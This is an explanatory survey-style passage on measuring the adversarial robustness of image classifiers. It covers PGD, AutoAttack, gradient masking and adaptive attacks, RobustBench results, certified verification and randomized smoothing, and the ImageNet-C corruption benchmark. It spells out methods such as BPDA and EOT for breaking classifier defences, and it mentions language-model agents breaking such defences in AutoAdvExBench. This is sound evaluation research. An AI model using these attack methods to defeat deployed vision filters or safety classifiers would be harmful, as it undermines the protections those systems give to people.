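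$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back in step 4, the "projection" in the attack's name. Suppose a value starts at brightness level 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The random start puts it at 103. If a brighter value raises the loss, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves down to 106. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

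An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compared FGSM with PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, because the better searches found more inputs that it misclassified.

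Repeating the attack from several random starting points also finds more errors, because a search from one point can get stuck where a search from another would not. The tester counts an image as a failure if any start produces an error. On the team's MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under attack with 40 steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

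Mądry and colleagues say that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst change, but they trusted PGD because they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture doesn't hold for neural networks in general, but it has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since a much more elaborate test later measured 44.04% robust accuracy for a released version.

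A tester cannot judge robustness from how the loss rises during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the predicted label changed separated the networks more clearly.

### Step sizes and vanishing gradients

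Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify the fixed step size as one of two causes of many of PGD's failures. With large steps the search keeps jumping over the best points, and with small steps it explores too little. In their tests the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so PGD with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than PGD with 50.

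Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image it has found. The tester chooses only the number of iterations.

The other cause is the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, its gradient is

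$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and the other class a score of 1. Then $p_y$ is 0.73 and the factor in front, $1 - p_y$, is 0.27. Now multiply all the network's scores by 100. This doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so the network gives the same labels and is exactly as robust as before. But $1 - p_y$ is now about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which a computer rounds to zero when it subtracts $p_y$ from 1, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stops moving.

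This happens in practice. On a 2019 network by Atzmon and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while other attacks got it down to about 41%. Croce and Hein showed that simply dividing the network's scores by a large constant was enough to make PGD effective. They also proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

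Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss doesn't change.

### AutoAttack

No single attack works best on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
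- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. It runs for nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine wrong classes. The tester then checks whether that change is within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the classifier and no gradients.

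An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. To save time, the software runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images on which the earlier attacks failed. The table shows why the combination matters, using four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

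| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

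Pang and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of zero, but a tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked it far above the others. FAB did not lower the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, against which Square Attack worked best. Where some images survive every attack, the combined figure is also lower than the best single attack's, because the attacks flip partly different sets of images, as A and B did in the example.

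Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 200 iterations from 180 starts and gave 52.81%, compared with 52.84% from AutoAttack. An ordinary attack with enough iterations and starts can therefore match AutoAttack, whose figure is also only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

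### Gradient masking

Some defences make a classifier harder to attack without making it more robust. Suppose a developer adds a filter that rounds each brightness value to the nearest of eight levels before the network receives the image. For almost every image, a sufficiently tiny change leaves the rounded version unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changes that cross a rounding threshold still reach the network, and harmful combinations of them may be as common as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

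Athalye and colleagues studied defences that mask gradients by design and developed a countermeasure for each cause they found. When a component such as the rounding filter destroys the gradient, the attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally to get its output but replaces the component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a filter barely changes the image, the attacker can simply leave it out of the gradient computation. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

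Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so that a gradient from one run may be useless for the next. Here the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws $r$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). A third group of defences passes the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem in other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

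Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that had no proofs of robustness but were described as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Six of those fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without any added adversarial training, and the other fell to 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

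The study also lists five signs that a test has probably run into masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. This should be impossible, since the attacker could turn the picture into something else entirely.
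- Random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

All of these show that the search is failing, because in each case a method with less information or less freedom does at least as well as one with more. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't appear to have this problem. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2% or higher. But the difference between attacks can be small. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left 90.57%. Using only gradient-based attacks can therefore overestimate the robust accuracy of even a well-tested network by about two points.

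Many researchers then treated the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case of masking. Their objection concerns defences that inject random noise into a network. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same about their own list. Any one of the signs is good evidence that a robust accuracy figure is too high, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that it is right.

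### Attacks adapted to the defence

The countermeasures above require the attacker to know how the defence works. An evaluation that uses this knowledge is called adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which their developers had already evaluated adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

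They needed no new techniques. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that could be highest on an image the classifier still got right. The attacks that worked were generally simpler than the ones that had failed. Tramèr and colleagues identified the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on, wrote a loss aimed at those, and stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained against an attack that the defence itself had weakened.

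k-Winners-Take-All, from the last row of the table, was one of the thirteen. In each layer of the network it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the network's scores jump about and the gradient at one point reveals almost nothing about the points nearby. Its developers intended this. With an adapted attack, Tramèr and colleagues brought a version that also used adversarial training down to 0.16%.

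They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested something close to this claim by asking language models to break published defences without human help. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, while an agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results date from March 2025, and later models would probably do better, but a fifth of the real defences is already too many for the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated to be quite right.

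Claims of robustness have continued to be refuted. Talluri describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans each picture before the classifier receives it. The defense's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers correctly computed the gradients and sampled the randomness. Also in 2025, Li and colleagues studied TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced along with the split into standard and boundary error. Some training settings for TRADES also produce networks with masked gradients, so a tester can't assume that adversarial training rules masking out.

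These problems also arise with newer kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models that take images as input, still warns about masking, too few iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that adversarial training has remained effective in tests, but that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

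### A recent figure that is probably too high

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255 without adversarial training, which would be remarkable if it holds up. Because the network is random, they used a version of AutoAttack that runs only the two kinds of Auto-PGD and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. They also ran several other attacks.

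| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, random version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 5 starts | 76.10% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack, as it should be if the gradients are informative. But the last row shows the second warning sign. Images altered to fool a different network, without using the gradients of the one under test, lowered accuracy about six points more than AutoAttack did with full access. The same kind of test on Mądry and colleagues' network gave the opposite result. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images made to fool an ordinarily trained copy, but 50.0% under the same seven-step attack run directly on the network.

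Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They still report 76.63% as their main result and claim a 5.34-point lead over the best earlier random defence, at 71.29%. But the most successful attack sets the upper bound on robust accuracy, so the figure to quote from their results is 70.59%, which is below that of the earlier defence. Counting only the images classified correctly under every attack in the table would probably lower it again. The network may still be robust, and 70% would be impressive without adversarial training. But nobody has yet published an attack designed around the oscillators, so the true figure could be far lower.

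### RobustBench and its two columns

With RobustBench, Croce and colleagues aim to test every defence in the same way. Its maintainers run AutoAttack independently of the defences' developers. They exclude three kinds of classifier that standard attacks handle badly: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Habibi and colleagues' random network would therefore be excluded. These rules leave out some legitimate defences, which Croce and colleagues accept in order to keep the ranking reliable.

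The leaderboard gives two robust accuracies for each network. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the result of the standard test. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest figure that any attack has produced, including attacks that outsiders submit, and the leaderboard ranks networks by it. In a copy from April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ changes has 99 rows. The two figures are identical in 83 of them and differ by at most 0.13 points in another 11. The table below shows the largest differences. Its last column gives the best known robust accuracy of the existing network that each network's developers started from.

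| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to an earlier network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | none |

MeanSparse is an operator that developers insert into a network after training. It seemed to add 1.57 points of robust accuracy to the best network on the list when tested with AutoAttack alone. That gain became a loss of 0.61 points under Auto-PGD with BPDA, the substitution that Athalye and colleagues devised for components that spoil the gradient. The loss is only 61 images in 10,000, perhaps too few to show that MeanSparse does harm, but the improvement disappeared. On the earlier network, an apparent gain of about one point became a loss of about two.

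The stable neural ODE adds to an existing network a block that is meant to steer slightly different images towards the same internal state. Its robust accuracy fell seven points when an attacker used the original network to create altered images and then tested them on the defended one. Apparently the block made the classifier harder to attack directly but left it open to changes that already fooled the original network. For all three additions, the original network now has higher robust accuracy than the defended one.

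k-Winners-Take-All fell from the 52.4% that its developers reported to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. This case led them to build a warning into AutoAttack, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The leaderboard shows the warning for k-Winners-Take-All and the stable neural ODE, but not for either MeanSparse entry, so a network can avoid it and still have a figure that is two or three points too high.

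Agreement between the two columns can mean that AutoAttack found nearly every harmful change, or that nobody has tried anything stronger. The first explanation is plausible for plain adversarially trained networks, which many researchers have attacked for years. It is less plausible for a network with an unusual component that only its own developers have examined. Even for well-studied defences, robust accuracy may be a little lower than AutoAttack's estimate. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues, designed for cases where one part of the loss outweighs the rest, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 such defences.

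## Proving a minimum robust accuracy

An attack gives a maximum for robust accuracy, never a minimum. To establish a minimum, a tester needs a proof for each image that no allowed change can make the classifier get it wrong. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs, and certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier finds one. It is the lower end of a bracket whose upper end comes from attacks:

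$$\text{certified robust accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

For some images, no attack changes the model's prediction and no verifier proves that the prediction is safe. These undecided images count as failures in the certified figure and as successes in the empirical figure, so the gap between the two figures is the share of undecided images.

Suppose a verifier proves that five of the six robust photographs among the ten are robust, while attack A, as before, misses image 3. Certified robust accuracy is 50% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%. One of the two undecided photographs is robust and the other is fragile, but the tester can't tell which. A low certified figure may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the verifier is weak.

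### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

A proof usually concerns the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the score of another class. If the margin stays above zero under every allowed change, the model can't predict the other class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) follows the usual rule of certifying an image only when the lower bounds on all of them are positive.

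The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with two input values, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and two neurons. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, as most image networks do:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 - h_2$$

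For the unaltered input, $h_1$ is 1.0, $h_2$ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.8. An attacker can change each input value by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7 for $x_1$, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for $x_2$.
2. The sum $h_1$ is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the difference $h_2$ is at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

This is above zero, so the input is provably safe at a budget of 0.1. At a budget of 0.3, $x_1$ runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and $x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.7. Then $h_1$ can be as low as 0.4 and $h_2$ as high as 0.8, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4 and the input is undecided.

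No attacker can reach −0.4, because getting $h_1$ down to 0.4 requires $x_1 = 0.3$, while getting $h_2$ up to 0.8 requires $x_1 = 0.9$. IBP computes each neuron's range separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. In this example it proves safety only for budgets below 0.2, although the network is safe for every budget below 0.4.

The slack builds up from layer to layer, so IBP proves very little about most networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can fix this. Developers compute the loss from the worst margin the intervals allow, and the network adapts until its intervals are tight. Surprisingly, training with more precise bounds tends to give worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma,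 2026) mentions one possible explanation, that precise bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

### Splitting the undecided cases

A complete verifier can settle the case IBP left open. At a budget of 0.3, $h_2$ is the only neuron that could be either on (positive) or off (zero), so the verifier checks each possibility separately.

- If $h_2$ is on, the margin is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2.
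- If $h_2$ is off, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.4.

The margin is positive either way, so the input is safe.

One uncertain neuron gives two cases, but 50 uncertain neurons can give 2^50, or about a million billion. Modern verifiers use branch-and-bound to avoid checking them all. They compute a quick bound for a whole group of cases, discard the group if the bound is positive, and split it into smaller groups if it isn't. This often saves a lot of work, but because the problem is NP-hard, no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of cases in the worst case. Testers therefore set a time limit, and any image the verifier can't settle within it stays undecided.

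Melis and colleagues ran into this limit with an adversarially trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. It kept 41.99% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They record its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are weak evidence for that, since a verifier that could certify 20% of all images would still fail on all ten about one time in nine. However, spending 1,000 seconds on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take 116 days.

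Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, so a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, and they had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

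### A narrow bracket and what it costs

The small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a standard accuracy of 44.73%, which means it classifies 4,473 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy under attack is 32.64% (3,264 images) and its proven accuracy is 32.24% (3,224 images), a gap of 0.4 points, or 40 images.

| Images | What happens |
|---|---|
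| 5,527 | The network is wrong without any change |
| 1,209 | The network is right at first, but an attack flips the label |
| 40 | Undecided |
| 3,224 | Proven safe |

The range is narrow, but the small network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. The network at the top of the same list has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy of 73.71% under attack, but the list gives no proven minimum for it. Almost anyone would expect it to be more robust than the small network, and years of attacks on similar networks support that. But a new attack could still lower the 73.71%, while no attack could push the small network below its proven minimum of 32.24%.

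The small network dates from 2020. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images while keeping its interval bounds tight. At 8/255, the network has a standard accuracy of 53.69%, an accuracy under attack of 36.69% and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. SortNet, an earlier network with a specialised design, has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison, 40.39%, and a standard accuracy of 54.84%.

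These certified figures are more than 30 points below the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench. Better proofs would close little of that gap, since only 0.85% of the images are undecided for AD-CERT's network and a perfect verifier could add less than a point. Training for provability also directly explains only a small part of it. The teacher, which has the same design but no such training, is only 41.99% accurate under attack, about five points more than the network that imitates it. The other 32 points separate the teacher from the top RobustBench network, which is far larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Provable training might eventually benefit from that scale too, but verifying such a large network would be much harder.

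Wider brackets can overlap, leaving a ranking undecided. Melis and colleagues also trained networks for a budget of 2/255, using the same teacher and verifier for each method.

| Method | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

The CC-DIST network has higher accuracy under attack, but the AD-CERT network has a higher proven minimum. The true robust accuracy of the CC-DIST network is somewhere between 59.80% and 69.97%. The possible range for AD-CERT falls entirely within that one, so these results can't establish which network is more robust. AD-CERT's network is better only in that a user can be sure of more of its answers.

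### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers that examine individual neurons struggle with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by treating the network as a black box. They start with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and build a new one, the smoothed classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. In symbols,

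$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ with the largest } \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. If $f$ gives the winning class with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 distance smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter $g$'s answer. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.

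If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, with 90% of them labelled "cat". An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the other labels lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the cloud moves. Since 10% of the cloud lies beyond this boundary, it is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. If the attacker moves the cloud by 0.32, "cat" still gets 74% of the votes. At 0.64, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied.

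Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from $p$ alone, because the worst arrangement is always possible. A real network's boundary is rarely so unfavourable, so $g$ may well be robust to larger changes than this method can certify.

#### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps.

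1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Work out a lower limit for $p$ that is correct with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula for $R$. Otherwise abstain.

If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. If it labels 90 of only 100 copies "cat", the limit is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the winning class is correct and the radius is at least as large as the budget. Abstentions count as failures.

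Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a finite sample can't show that $p$ is exactly 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.25$, that many samples can certify a radius of at most about 0.80, so the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 57.02% at a radius of 0.5 and exactly 0% at 1.0. The zero results from this limit and doesn't show whether the classifier is fragile at that distance. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 increased certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 19.34% but reduced it at 0.5 to 32.17%, because the heavier noise hides more of the picture.

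Sun and colleagues respond by using a second network to set the noise level for each image. They smooth and certify this network too, because an attacker might try to change the noise level it sets. They then use the smaller of the two radii. This raises the average time to certify an image from 14 to 23 seconds.

#### What the guarantee covers

At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being false, so a test of 10,000 images could produce ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason, though they find that correcting for it makes a negligible difference. Interval bounds and complete verifiers don't have this risk because they don't rely on sampling.

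The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base classifier $f$, used alone on a single image, may have a robust accuracy of zero. A company that certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ because it is faster has no guarantee.

Each prediction by $g$ requires a vote, but the vote can be much smaller when no certificate is needed. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds to certify an image. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different winner within the certified radius, but an attacker can still force an abstention there by pushing the vote close to a tie.

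### The best certified figures of 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracies are measured at different budgets, so comparing them directly can be misleading. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, while SortNet's is 40.39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's, to cover every change that SortNet's budget allows. Sun and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier certifies 8.83% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, so smoothing does far worse than SortNet on the ℓ∞ test.

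LipNeXt proves robustness by limiting how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. In the two-class case, the network gives one score, and its sign decides the label. The network is called 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes the score by more than that distance. If such a network gives a score of 0.6, no input change smaller than 0.6 can flip the label. The proof takes one run of the network and no sampling. Building the network is difficult because the limits of its layers multiply. Ten layers that could each double a distance have a combined limit of 1,024, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Hu and colleagues therefore use layers that preserve distances exactly, and scaled the design to two billion parameters.

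On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 72/255 (about 0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Smoothing does better for larger ℓ2 changes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracies of 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, on 500 images. At 36/255, though, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 81.7%, higher than the smoothed classifier's 75.2% accuracy with no attack.

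Smoothing leads by much more on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a ready-made image generator before classifying it. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier to cope with the generator's worst mistakes and report 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. LipNeXt, whose proof needs no sampling, certifies 22.4% at 1.0, far below the 64% that smoothing reaches.

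The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget. The two figures in each row come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of a single network.

| Test | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40.39% (SortNet) | 73.71% (best on RobustBench) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 65.20% (AD-CERT) | 73.62% (the same method without interval bounds) |
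| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 62.8% (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 77.1% (ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, Scionis and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 29% (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 34.3% (ℓ∞-trained network, Scionis and colleagues) |

The difference is largest at the most common budget, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The small difference on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because Scionis and colleagues' network was not trained to resist ℓ2 changes. The certified figure is also uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. On the full test set, their 29% could be anything from about 21% to 39%, and their 74% at the smaller budget anything from about 65% to 82%. Sun and colleagues report 60.6% at that smaller budget with a different classifier.

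I left one higher figure out of the table because it is an estimate, not a proven minimum. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, more than 15 points above Hedayatnia and colleagues. Their formula for the radius needs a limit on how fast the output of one part of the network can change near each image. LipNeXt has such a limit by design, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with a method called CLEVER. If the estimate is too low for an image, the radius is too large and the certificate may be false. They state no confidence level for how often this happens. The network may be very robust, but an attack within the same budget that left fewer than 78.2% of the images correctly classified would show that the figure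 is too high.

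## Measuring accuracy under corruption and distribution shift

Attacks and proofs both concern the worst change that an attacker could make. Papers also use "robust accuracy" when there is no attacker, for ordinary accuracy on images altered by fog, blur or noise, or on a freshly collected test set. "Accuracy under shift" is a clearer name for this second kind of figure. A distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs that the classifier receives later. RobustBench has leaderboards for natural corruptions as well as its adversarial ones, and for the natural corruptions Croce and colleagues average accuracy over the types and strengths of corruption.

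Suppose a tester makes 75 corrupted versions of each of the ten photographs, and the classifier gets 60 versions of each photograph right. Its accuracy under shift is 60/75, or 80%. Its worst-case accuracy over the same versions is 0%, because every photograph has at least one version that the classifier gets wrong.

Accuracy under shift can also be higher than standard accuracy, because the altered or new images form a second sample that may be easier than the first. This could happen with the brightened copies of the ten photographs.

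### ImageNet-C and corruption error

The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation photographs. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
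- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur did little to improve performance on other types of blur.

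The scoring works with error rates, so lower is better. Write $E_{\text{clean}}$ for a network's error on the unaltered photographs and $E_{s,c}$ for its error under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The tester adds up the five errors for each type and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

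The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this corruption error over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The division also makes AlexNet's own mCE 100%.

A network's mCE can fall just because the network makes fewer mistakes on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a second score, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

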